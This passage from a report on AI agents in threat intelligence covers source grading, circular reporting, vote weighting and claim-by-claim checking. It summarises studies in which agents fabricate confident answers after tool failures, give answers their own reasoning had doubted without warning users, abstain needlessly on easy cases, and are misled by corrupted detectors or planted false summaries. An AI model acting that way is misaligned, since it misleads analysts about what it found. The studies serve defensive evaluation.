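Many reports are too vague to have a single right answer. If an IP address appears only in a list at the end, one analyst may assume that the attackers used it to control their malware, while a stricter analyst leaves the field empty. SentinelLabs accepted both answers in ambiguous cases. Server ownership was one of two details for which the expert annotators often accepted more than one value. Models switched between acceptable answers from one run to the next, even with randomness set to a minimum where the model allowed it. The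 hospital may therefore get a different answer about who owns a server each time it runs the agent, and that answer determines how much to block. Running the extraction several times and recording "unclear" when the answers differ would at least make the problem visible.

The models missed some indicators in dense tables, for example where one row listed several hashes. The system also read only text, so it skipped commands and code that appeared as images in the reports. SentinelLabs measured accuracy on the details only for indicators that each model had found, so a model could score well by missing the hard ones.

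The tests also covered whole attack sequences. SentinelOne's "Correctness Score" for these checks their structure, such as whether the steps form a loop, and whether their ATT&CK codes exist and fit the catalogue's hierarchy. A sequence could pass all these checks and still describe events that the report never mentions.

SentinelLabs also tested whether two models make the same mistakes. The errors of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were closely linked when the models judged what a server was for, but less so when they judged the stage of the attack. Because of this link, and because both models had read the same report, their agreement on a server's purpose is weak confirmation.

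### Grading with the Admiralty code

The Admiralty code grades a source with a letter and the information with a number. British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. SANS, a security training organisation, presents it as a tool for cyber threat intelligence.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
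| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Dragos reproduces the definitions from NATO's 2003 standard, STANAG 2511. The letters depend on a source's past performance, so a source that nobody has used before gets an F, however professional it looks. Grade 1 requires certainty that the information comes from a different source than the existing reports. Without that certainty, the highest grade is 2. Grade 3 is for new information that fits what analysts already know of the target's behaviour, and grades 4 and 5 are for information that conflicts with it. Vendor B's attribution gets a 3 because it fits Group A's known habits but has no independent confirmation.

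Grading reports by how well they fit known behaviour can make an early mistake harder to correct. If the agent has wrongly decided that Group A is responsible, further reports that fit Group A will get a 3, while an accurate report about a second group may get a worse grade of 4. The reviewer therefore needs to see which earlier claims the agent compared the new one with.

Under the code, graders should judge reliability and credibility independently, since a good source can repeat a mistake and a poor one can be right. There is little evidence that they do. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1968 experiment by Baker, McKendry and Mace in which graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. A 1978 study by Miron and colleagues suggests that graders use the source's reliability as a clue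 to whether the information is true. That is sensible up to a point, because reliable sources are right more often. But if a grader gives a claim a 2 because its source is a B, a reader who treats the two marks as separate evidence counts the source's reliability twice. Hiding the publisher's name from whoever grades credibility would reduce this double counting.

Readers also have trouble interpreting the grades. Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and 175 people without that training, to rate information with various grades. Analysts judged E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5 information, though the difference was small and did not appear in the other two pairs of mixed grades. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 above E1. The wording of a question can therefore reverse the order of two reports with unchanged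 grades. An earlier study found that when people rated the same grades twice, they were less consistent on mixed grades than on matching ones. Kelly and colleagues used a different scoring formula and found that analysts were least consistent on matching grades, so it remains unclear whether mixed grades cause the inconsistency.

Software should at least store the two grades separately. OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence*, part of the manual for a threat intelligence platform, gives the example of a provider rated B whose report an analyst rates 2. STIX 2.1's conversion table covers only the number, with 1 becoming a confidence of 90, 2 becoming 70 and 3 becoming 50. Claims graded B1 and E1 would therefore both have a confidence of 90.

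### When a model assigns the grades

A language model can grade thousands of sources, but it may do so on the wrong basis. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the home pages of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers of the models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which are now old, with ratings by human experts at two companies. The models labelled as unreliable 85% to 97% of the outlets that one company, NewsGuard, rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also gave that label to 33% of the outlets NewsGuard rated reliable. The other company rated credibility as high, medium or low, and the models matched more than 90% of its high and low ratings. GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the medium outlets unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half.

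The keywords the models gave for their decisions help explain this. The models associated unreliable outlets with sensationalism and conspiracy, and reliable ones with neutral, factual language. They also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Tone is a poor guide in threat intelligence because nearly every vendor writes in the same dry technical style, including the one that named the wrong group. Many sources in this field probably belong in the middle grades, where the models were least consistent.

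Narrow questions may work better than an overall grade. Bianchi, Pinelli and Petrocchi had a model and three experts apply six reliability criteria to 352 Italian news articles and found good agreement. *SourceBench* (2026), a test of the web sources that AI systems cite, scores several criteria from 1 to 5 and separates those about a page's content from those about its source. Some criteria would need adjusting for threat intelligence. For example, *SourceBench* lowers the relevance score of most texts under 300 characters, but a hospital's two-line notice may be the most original source available.

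A model cannot establish a source's track record by reading a page. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models treat conflicting facts, distinguishes between credibility presumed from the type of source, such as a government or a newspaper, and credibility based on what third parties say about the source. Neither measures how often Vendor B has been right. A more dependable method would be for ordinary software to log each source's past claims and their outcomes, and derive the letter grade from that log. The model would answer only questions about the text, such as whether the post includes the vendor's own evidence. The grade should also depend on the kind of claim. Analysts can often check indicators but can seldom settle attributions, so Vendor B might deserve a B for its indicators and an F for its attributions.

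### Linking names to groups

Entity linking means deciding which names in different documents refer to the same thing. This is trivial for file hashes but difficult for threat groups, because each vendor clusters the intrusions it sees among its own customers and names each cluster itself. One vendor may group intrusions by malware and another by servers, so two clusters can share some intrusions without being the same. *Source Rating*, a practitioner's online guide, therefore advises care in mapping vendors' names to each other.

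Cheng and colleagues use Lazarus, Hidden Cobra and APT38 as an example of three names for one adversary. ATT&CK, however, has long kept separate entries for Lazarus Group and APT38, because some researchers apply the name Lazarus to all North Korean state activity while others track smaller groups within it. If an agent merges its search results for all three names into one profile, it takes one side of that disagreement without telling the reader.

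Suppose Vendor B's cluster contains ten intrusions and Vendor C's contains eight, with five in common. Treating the two names as synonyms gives Group A a history of 13 intrusions, although the vendors agree on only five. If the three that only Vendor C includes were attacks on hospitals by somebody else, this history wrongly attributes them to Group A. When the agent later searches for groups that attack hospitals, it will find Group A and may treat the result as new evidence that the group does so.

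A missed link also does damage, because it splits one group's history and makes each half look less active. But it is easier to repair than a wrong merge, because an analyst can join two profiles quickly, whereas separating a merged profile means working out which report each statement came from. The agent should therefore keep the name each publisher used and store the link between names as a separate claim, with its own passage, date and grade. It should also record whether the groups are identical, whether they overlap or whether one is part of the other. STIX allows some of this. Adding a name to a group's aliases treats the two as one, while a "related-to" relationship connects them and keeps both histories intact.

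### When several reports share one origin

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm each other but rest on one original source. Bayes' rule shows how much this can distort a conclusion. To update the odds of a claim after a report, the rule multiplies them by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

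Suppose the hospital's analyst starts with a 20% probability that Group A was responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. Three reports then name Group A, and each would be three times as likely to appear if Group A was responsible.

| Independent reports | Odds for Group A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |

If all three reports repeat Vendor B's post, the second and third add no evidence, because they would have appeared whether or not Vendor B was right. The probability that Group A is guilty is then about 43%, but an agent that counts each report as separate evidence would put it at 87%.

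If the reports are partly dependent, the probability lies between 43% and 87%. Suppose two other vendors read Vendor B's post and then find some support in their own logs. If each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 once the first is known, the probability is about 63%. These ratios are invented, and a real analyst could only estimate them roughly, but the gap between 43% and 87% comes entirely from assuming that the reports are independent.

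The agent can trace a common origin by following links and phrases such as "according to" back to a page that presents its own evidence, then recording that page as the original source. Publication dates rule out some routes, since an article cannot depend on a post that appeared later, but the agent should check whether either page has changed since publication. OpenCTI's manual gives the example of a government response team that readers consider reliable even though it relays other sources. The agent should record such a team as the publisher and the source behind it as the origin.

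Many articles don't link to their sources, so the agent has to compare their contents. Identical lists of indicators in the same order suggest copying, as do matching sentences or the same unusual rounding of a figure. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence, because two vendors who investigate separately may both report the correct address but are unlikely to make the same typing error in a file hash. Ordinary software can make most of these comparisons, and a model can look for paraphrases. Feeds need the same checks, because an entry that appears in five of them within hours of its first publication probably has one origin.

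Separate investigations can share a weakness. If two vendors find the same malware at different hospitals, they have made two independent observations. If both then name Group A because it used that malware last year, their attributions rest on one assumption, which fails if the malware's code has leaked and other criminals can use it. Recording observations and inferences separately helps here too. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which examines how models weigh competing reports, treats independence as a separate cue from a source's identity, its past reliability, the quality of its evidence and the timing of events. If each record has a field for independence, software can count origins without relying on the model to notice the overlap.

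When the agent cannot find an origin, it should enter "unknown" and grade the claim's credibility no better than 2, as the NATO definitions require. Counting all reports of unknown origin as one is also prudent, particularly because someone who wants to mislead can publish the same falsehood under several names. When reports from different origins contradict each other, the grades alone do not settle which to believe.

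The draft should also state the common origin. ICD 206 encourages a short summary of the sources behind a product, including which of them meaningfully corroborate each other. In the hospital case, that summary could read, "Four pages name Group A, but all rely on Vendor B's investigation at one hospital."

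## Resolving conflicts between sources

Suppose the agent finds another report on the hospital intrusions, in which Vendor C investigated a different one of the five hospitals and blames a different gang, Group Z. Vendor C did its own investigation, so tracing links back to a common origin will not remove the conflict. Both vendors are right if a different gang broke into each hospital, and the agent would miss that possibility if it sided with the vendor that has the better grade.

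### Why sources disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response to a conflict depends on its cause. Expert annotators at Google Research compared the web search results for 458 questions. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary answers in 115, conflicting opinions or research findings in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. Answers are complementary if one person could accept all of them, for example because the question has two meanings. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts do not show how common each kind is on the web.

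The table adapts this scheme to the hospital case and adds faulty tools.

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | One feed ties an address to Group A, and a newer one to a laboratory | Compare the dates of the observations | Use the observation that fits the period in question |
| Different incidents | Vendors B and C name different groups at different hospitals | Compare victims, dates and file hashes | Report two findings |
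| Different definitions | One vendor counts hospitals with encrypted servers, another counts every hospital the intruders entered | Find out what each figure counts | Give both figures with their definitions |
| Real disagreement | Both vendors studied the same malware and named different groups | Rule out the causes above | Present both judgements and their evidence |
| Faulty tool | A lookup returns the record for the wrong address | Repeat the query and open the raw record | Discard the output and repair the tool |

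The newest observation is not always the relevant one. If the hospital wants to know who used a server in August, a lease that began in September does not matter.

Models are only moderately good at this sorting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models that Cattan and colleagues tested, named the right type of conflict 65% of the time. Faulty tools are especially hard to recognise because their output can look normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials with tools that sometimes failed. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so some of the 59% were probably false alarms that coincided with a real failure.

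An agent that doesn't notice a faulty tool may base its answer on bad data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a specific, confident answer that the agent had never obtained. These fabrications usually began when the agent accepted bad data on first contact, before it retried anything. A second model that checked the agent's work against the tools' output made them less common.

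### Counting votes and weighing them

Once the agent has ruled out the other causes of a conflict, it still has to choose which claim to accept. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which treats all sources as equally reliable. A better rule gives more weight to sources that have been right more often.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, such as whether the intruders controlled a particular server, before any source is consulted. A source that is right 90% of the time then answers yes, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time answer no. The calculation below assumes that the sources err independently and are as accurate on yes as on no.

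- If the true answer is yes, the probability of these three reports is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081.
- If the true answer is no, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049.
- The probability of yes is therefore 0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 0.049), or about 62%.

Yes is still the more likely answer, although two of the three sources report no, because the source reporting yes is more reliable. An equivalent method gives each source a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, then adds up the weights on each side. The 90% source has a weight of 2.20, while the two 70% sources have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. If a third 70% source reported no, the probability of yes would fall to 41%.

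This calculation is wrong when sources share errors. If all three 70% sources copied the same report, the probability of yes is 79% instead of 41%, which reverses the answer. Shared errors also make majority voting less accurate. Over many questions, a vote among one 90% source and two independent 70% sources is right about 87% of the time, which is already worse than always following the 90% source. If the two 70% sources always agree because they share an origin, they decide every vote, and the vote's accuracy drops to 70%.

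Asking several language models to vote has the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

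### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Weighting sources by accuracy requires past answers that somebody has checked, and these seldom exist for attributions. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each source's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. They wanted to recover the facts about patients from recorded answers that sometimes differed. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews the family of methods that theirs belongs to. These methods estimate how reliable the sources are while merging their conflicting data.

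For yes-or-no questions, the procedure works like this, in the version that *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out.

1. Guess each source's accuracy, starting somewhere between 50% and 100%.
2. For every question, combine the sources' answers with those accuracies, as in the calculation above, to get a probability of yes.
3. Treat these probabilities as provisional answers, and re-estimate each source's accuracy from how often it matched them.
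4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The full method estimates how often each source is correct when the true answer is yes and, separately, how often it is correct when the true answer is no. This suits a feed that catches nearly every malicious address but also lists many harmless ones.

The method assumes that sources err independently once the true answer is fixed, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this its key assumption. Suppose three feeds classify 100 addresses. Feeds X and Y always agree, and feed Z differs from them on 40. If the method estimates one accuracy per feed and starts all three at 70%, the first round gives 84% for X and Y and 68% for Z. The second gives 96% and 62%, and the estimates settle at 100% and 60%. That is reasonable if X and Y reached their answers separately. But if Y copies X, their agreement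 is no evidence that either is accurate, and Z may be the best feed. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because the feeds' answers are the same in both.

### An experiment with four intrusion detectors

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) compared these rules with language models on a large public dataset of network traffic. The task was to classify each flow (the record of one connection) as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack, such as password guessing. Four detectors each gave an answer and a confidence level. Two were machine-learning classifiers that were almost never wrong, one was a short set of rules with 99.3% accuracy, and one was an anomaly detector with 81.3% accuracy that could report only "benign" or "anomalous".

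Zhang then corrupted one, two or three detectors by replacing their answers with a shared false one, which labelled attacks as harmless traffic and harmless traffic as an attack. In some runs the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block of traffic, and in others the corrupted detectors varied from flow to flow. The false answers carried confidence levels taken from the same detector's correct answers, so the levels didn't reveal which answers were false.

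The study used open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the main comparison used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Without help, a model received only the detectors' answers, confidence levels and backgrounds. It then chose a label or abstained. Abstaining would pass the flow to a human analyst, but it counted as an error. The ranges below cover both patterns of corruption.

| Accuracy | No detector corrupted | One | Two | Three |
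|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Vote weighted by measured accuracy | 100% | 98% | 53–55% | 7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 100% | 87–100% | 45–84% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unaided | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unaided | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |

With one corrupted detector, the unaided models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 72%, nearly all of it because they abstained. They adopted the false label on no more than 2% of flows. With three corrupted detectors, they adopted it on 39% to 52% of flows. Their written reasons suggest they were mostly counting tools. When they abstained, 94% of their explanations cited conflict between the tools, even where three of the four agreed. When they adopted the false label, 95% cited the number of tools in agreement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy to 86–88% with one corrupted detector,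 but with three it made both models adopt the false label more often.

Even with uncorrupted detectors, Llama abstained on 63% of 300 flows where they disagreed, although it was right whenever it answered. Weighted voting and Dawid–Skene resolved at least 99% of the same flows. Zhang estimates that an unaided model would send analysts about 2,400 easily resolved flows per day of this traffic. That estimate appears to include every flow on which the detectors disagreed, and at Llama's abstention rate it would be closer to 1,500.

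Zhang also varied the confidence of a single corrupted detector. Higher confidence made the models abstain more often, but they adopted the false label on at most 9% of flows at any level. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 1% of flows when the false answer had a confidence of 0.5, and on 13% when it had 0.99. The 14-billion-parameter version abstained more often at every level. An attacker who controls one detector could therefore overload analysts with referrals even if the model never adopts a false label.

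### Checking the tools against independent evidence

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), begins with a vote that counts every detector equally, regardless of its stated confidence. It then measures conflict as the share of detectors that do not support the leading answer. Finally, it compares the flow's raw features, which the detectors cannot alter, with stored examples of each kind of traffic. This check supports an answer if the flow is closer to a stored example of that kind of traffic than to any example of another kind.

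If more than a quarter of the detectors dissent, or if the check does not support the leading answer, CAV examines the flow further, and either a fixed rule or a language model makes the decision. The rule picks whichever of the two leading candidates the check favours, and abstains if the check supports neither. The language model decides after reading the detectors' answers and the result of the check.

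| Accuracy | No detector corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| CAV with Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| CAV with Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |
| Weighted vote with the check as a fifth voter | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Independent check alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CAV improved on the unaided models in every corrupted condition. It called the language model on only 0.7% of clean traffic, but called it on every flow once two detectors were corrupted. The fixed rule matched or outperformed the models until three detectors were corrupted.

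An earlier version of CAV also weighted the detectors by their estimated accuracy, and it did worse. When the same two detectors stayed corrupted, Dawid–Skene rated them almost perfectly reliable, just as it would rate feeds X and Y. The true answer then often dropped off the list of candidates before the independent check could test it. Removing the weights raised the fixed rule's accuracy in that condition from 77% to 100%. When Zhang showed the model the combined probability from all the detectors, the model followed the corrupted majority almost every time, because the summary looked like separate evidence.

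These results are limited evidence for CAV because the independent check alone was right in every main condition, as the last row of the table shows. CAV succeeded by consulting a source that already had the answer. The check's task was also easy because Zhang split the traffic at random, so many test flows came from the same short attacks as the stored examples and were probably nearly identical to some of them.

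To test an imperfect check, Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of the stored examples, which cut the check's accuracy on its own to between 90% and 59%. With no more than one corrupted detector, CAV did about as badly as the check, even when all four detectors were right, while using the check as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 98% or above. With three corrupted detectors, CAV with a language model did better, scoring 81% to 52%, compared with 27% to 7% for the five-way vote. The better design therefore depends on whether several tools are likely to fail together and on how accurate the check is.

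Classifying traffic also differs greatly from reading reports. Zhang had up to 20,000 stored examples of each kind of traffic, while nobody has thousands of confirmed intrusions by Group A. The hospital's closest equivalent is its own raw logs, which neither vendor can change. Those logs can show whether a machine contacted 203.0.113.7, but not who controlled that address. The hospital can still follow CAV in disregarding a tool's own confidence and testing candidate answers against primary records, provided somebody has measured how reliable those records are.

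### Stronger models and contradictory documents

Zhang's models were small and dated from 2024. Tests of newer models show a different failure: agents accept false sources too readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results to give a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Across 14 models, the agents adopted the wrong answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, tested on a subset of the questions, adopted it about half the time. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning and even stated the right answer, then gave the wrong one without warning the user. Telling agents to verify tool results reduced the problem.

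The two experiments are compatible. Zhang's models received contradictory results from their tools, and many abstained. The altered search results conflicted only with the model's memory. Memory is no help with an intrusion that happened last week, so an agent needs another source to detect a conflict.

A second source is not always enough. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents 100 questions whose answers they had to piece together from records such as ledgers and delivery logs. Two separate chains of records led to each right answer, but no single document stated it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary that stated a wrong answer outright.

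| Model | Accuracy without the false summary | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every run with the false summary, but it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the summary. It therefore failed mainly because it stopped searching too soon, although in a few runs it gave the false answer after reading records that refuted it. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 in a single set of runs. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67, but the researchers wrote those instructions with the false summary in mind. GPT-5.4 was less likely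 to adopt the false claim when it was presented as an anonymous forum post, but presenting it as an official audit instead of a trade publication made almost no difference.

The benchmark is unusually hard because it states the false answer in a plain sentence but splits the true one into fragments. But threat intelligence often presents the same problem. A vendor may name "Group A" in a headline while the evidence against that attribution is in two log files and a footnote. The agent should therefore treat a direct answer as a claim to test and keep searching for the records behind it.

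A model may weigh documents badly even when it has all of them. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting texts. GPT-5 was right on 68% of conflicts about time, 62% of those involving misinformation and 44% of those involving a faulty inference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below 50% on faulty inferences. All seven models relied too heavily on whichever document came first. Shuffling the documents did not fix this, since one of them still had to come first. A designer can avoid some of this bias by having the agent extract claims from each document separately and using ordinary software to match the contradictory ones.

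Conflicts are still hard to resolve when the sources include structured data. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) paired text with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities much like a set of STIX records. When the text and the graph contradicted each other, Mistral Large lost between 16% and 63% of its score, depending on the test.

### When to present the disagreement

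Models tend to leave out disputes that they should report. Cattan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, presented conflicting opinions properly in only 36% of cases. It usually gave one side, or several with a strong tilt towards one. The figure rose to 73% when the model first had to name the type of conflict, and to 88% when the researchers told it the correct type. Naming the type first slightly worsened its answers where no conflict existed, from 78% to 75%, because it sometimes hedged on settled facts.

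Asking a model for balance did little in one study to make it acknowledge conflicts between sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into single claims and compares every claim with every source document. It flags claims that some documents support and others contradict, whereas common accuracy measures accept a claim if any document supports it. On 100 questions with conflicting evidence, about half the claims by GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B were both supported and contradicted by the documents but did not acknowledge the conflict. Prompts that asked for balance changed this share by about two percentage points at most, and one of them made Qwen3-32B worse. The same comparison could be run on a draft before release, since with Gemini 3.5 Flash it detected 90% of the conflicts in a labelled test set and rarely raised a false alarm.

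The agent should resolve conflicts between a current record and a stale one, or between a working tool and a broken one, and keep a note of how it did so. Readers gain nothing from seeing these conflicts in the report. A disagreement belongs in the report when sources with separate origins describe the same event in the same terms, the available evidence cannot settle which is right, and the answer could change what the reader does. How probable one side must be before the report adopts it depends on calibration and on how much harm a mistake would do.

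The report can present a disagreement without giving both sides equal weight. It should say what each source observed, what each inferred, what evidence would decide between them, and which decisions do not depend on the outcome. If Vendors B and C turn out to have studied the same intrusion, the entry might read, "Vendor B attributes the August intrusion to Group A because of shared malware settings. Vendor C attributes it to Group Z because of the servers used. Neither has published its samples, which could settle the question. Both saw the malware contact 203.0.113.7, so the case for blocking that address does not depend on who is right."

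## Finding errors in what the agent writes

A draft that presents the vendors' disagreement fairly can still give a wrong date, cite a page that doesn't support the sentence, or apply evidence from one hospital to all five. Someone has to check each claim, even if the agent is usually right.

### What 98% accuracy means for a whole report

Suppose a draft on the hospital intrusions makes 40 claims, each 98% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. More than half of such drafts therefore contain an error, and drafts with more claims are more likely to contain one. For 95% of drafts to be error-free, each claim would have to be right 99.87% of the time. If reviewers find and correct three-quarters of the errors, the share of error-free drafts rises from 45% to 82%.

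But errors often share a cause. If Vendor B's post is wrong, every claim the agent took from it may be wrong too. In the table, each claim is always 98% likely to be right, and only the number of claims that are all right or all wrong together varies.

| Structure of the draft | Drafts with no error | Average errors in a faulty draft |
|---|---|---|
| 40 independent claims | 45% | 1.4 |
| 8 sources, each behind 5 claims | 85% | 5.4 |
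| 1 source behind all 40 claims | 98% | 40 |

All three kinds of draft average 0.8 errors. Shared causes make clean drafts more common, but they make the faulty ones much worse.

Related errors also change what a spot check can find. A reviewer who checks 10 of the 40 claims at random has a 25% chance of finding the error if there is only one, but a 78% chance of finding at least one of five related errors. These odds hold only if the reviewer checks the claims against something other than the source of the mistake. If all five claims accurately repeat Vendor B's error, a reviewer who compares them with Vendor B's post will find nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore start with the claims that many others depend on, and look for separate evidence for them.

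### Checking a draft claim by claim

Suppose the draft cites Vendor B's post for this sentence: "In August 2026, Group A controlled malware at five hospitals from 203.0.113.7, after logging in with stolen staff accounts (T1078)." In the supporting passage, Vendor B reports that malware contacted the server in August, and attributes the server to Group A because of shared malware settings.

The reviewer first splits the sentence into claims, each small enough that it can't be half right. Every claim must keep its date, its place and any "probably", because dropping them can change its meaning. The reviewer then compares each claim with the evidence.

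| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malware contacted 203.0.113.7 in August | Vendor B reports this | Supported |
| Group A controlled the server | Vendor B infers this from shared settings | Restate as Vendor B's judgement |
| This happened at five hospitals | Vendor B investigated one | Unsupported |
| The intruders used stolen staff accounts | The passage doesn't mention accounts | Unsupported unless another source reports it |
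| The code for this behaviour is T1078 | ATT&CK uses T1078 for valid accounts | Right only if the claim about accounts is |

The citation is real and on topic, but it fully supports only one of the five claims. A reviewer who just opened the link and saw the address and the group's name would probably have approved the whole sentence.

Ordinary code can do part of the work at every step.

| Step | What code can do | What needs judgement |
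|---|---|---|
| Split the draft into claims | List every date, figure, name and identifier | Separate claims joined by words such as "after" and "so" |
| Find the supporting passage | Confirm that the page exists and the quoted words appear in the saved copy | Pick out the passage when the draft cites a whole page |
| Test whether the passage entails the claim | Flag numbers, dates and names that differ | Decide whether the meaning is the same |
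| Check identifiers against an authority | Look up CVE numbers and ATT&CK codes, and check formats | Decide whether the identifier fits this case |
| Search for contrary evidence | Run standard searches for corrections, rival groups and later reports | Decide whether a result weakens the claim |

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. Agents often write claims that go slightly beyond their sources, changing "may have used" to "used" or "some hospitals" to "the hospitals". A language model can check each claim first, preferably seeing only the claim and the passage so that it doesn't use the rest of the draft to supply what the passage leaves out. A person should judge the claims that would change what the hospital does.

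The identifier check catches invented CVE numbers and some misread ones. However, a check of the format alone would accept a software commit identifier as the hash of a malicious file. Code can also compare the product named in a CVE entry with the one named in the draft, since a flaw in printing software can't explain a break-in through remote access.

Searching for contrary evidence matters most when the cited source is wrong. For the server, useful queries would include its address with the hosting company's name, Vendor B's name with "correction", and the malware's name without Group A's. Doing this for all 40 claims would be slow, so it makes sense to reserve it for the attribution, the recommended actions and the claims they depend on.

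### How often citations fail

Some citations point to sources that don't exist. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, Deloitte Australia agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report that contained non-existent references and invented quotations from a federal judge. Code can find a dead link in seconds, but a page that has moved may look like one that never existed.

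A citation to a real page that doesn't support the sentence takes longer to find, because somebody has to read the page. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test of research agents, measures how often this happens by comparing claims with the pages they cite. Citation accuracy on the test ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with a search tool, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). At those rates, a report with 50 citations would have about three to 11 that don't support their sentences.

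Those systems date from the first half of 2025, and both figures are below the 98% used in the calculation above. A system that produces more good citations can also produce a larger share of bad ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system in the test, but Perplexity had a higher percentage of supported citations.

A newer benchmark, DRACO (2026), uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the agents' two weakest areas. The citation score suggests that citations were still a problem in 2026. Graders marked against detailed criteria, so 65% does not mean that 35% of the citations were wrong, and the drop from 94% does not show that agents have become worse.

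*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research systems, measures citations in two ways. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to. Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and ten correct citations were possible based on its sources. Accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

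Thoroughness can mislead in threat intelligence. If three news articles repeat Vendor B's post, citing all of them raises the score without adding evidence. Accuracy doesn't cover sentences that have no citation, so a buyer should ask what share of the claims that need a citation have one that supports them.

If a system consists of several agents, its developers also need to know which one introduced an error. Rewriting the drafting model's instructions would not help if the summariser had changed one hospital to five. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tests three open-source research systems agent by agent. It samples up to ten sentences from each agent on each of 20 tasks, discards those that need no citation and classifies the mistakes in the rest. A security team could do the same with its own system.

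### Errors that recur in threat intelligence

Those measurements cover research on general topics. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines errors that come from the nature of threat data. The researchers tested eight general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and seven models specialised in security on 28 kinds of task, such as linking a log entry to a known flaw, naming the attacker and recommending a patch.

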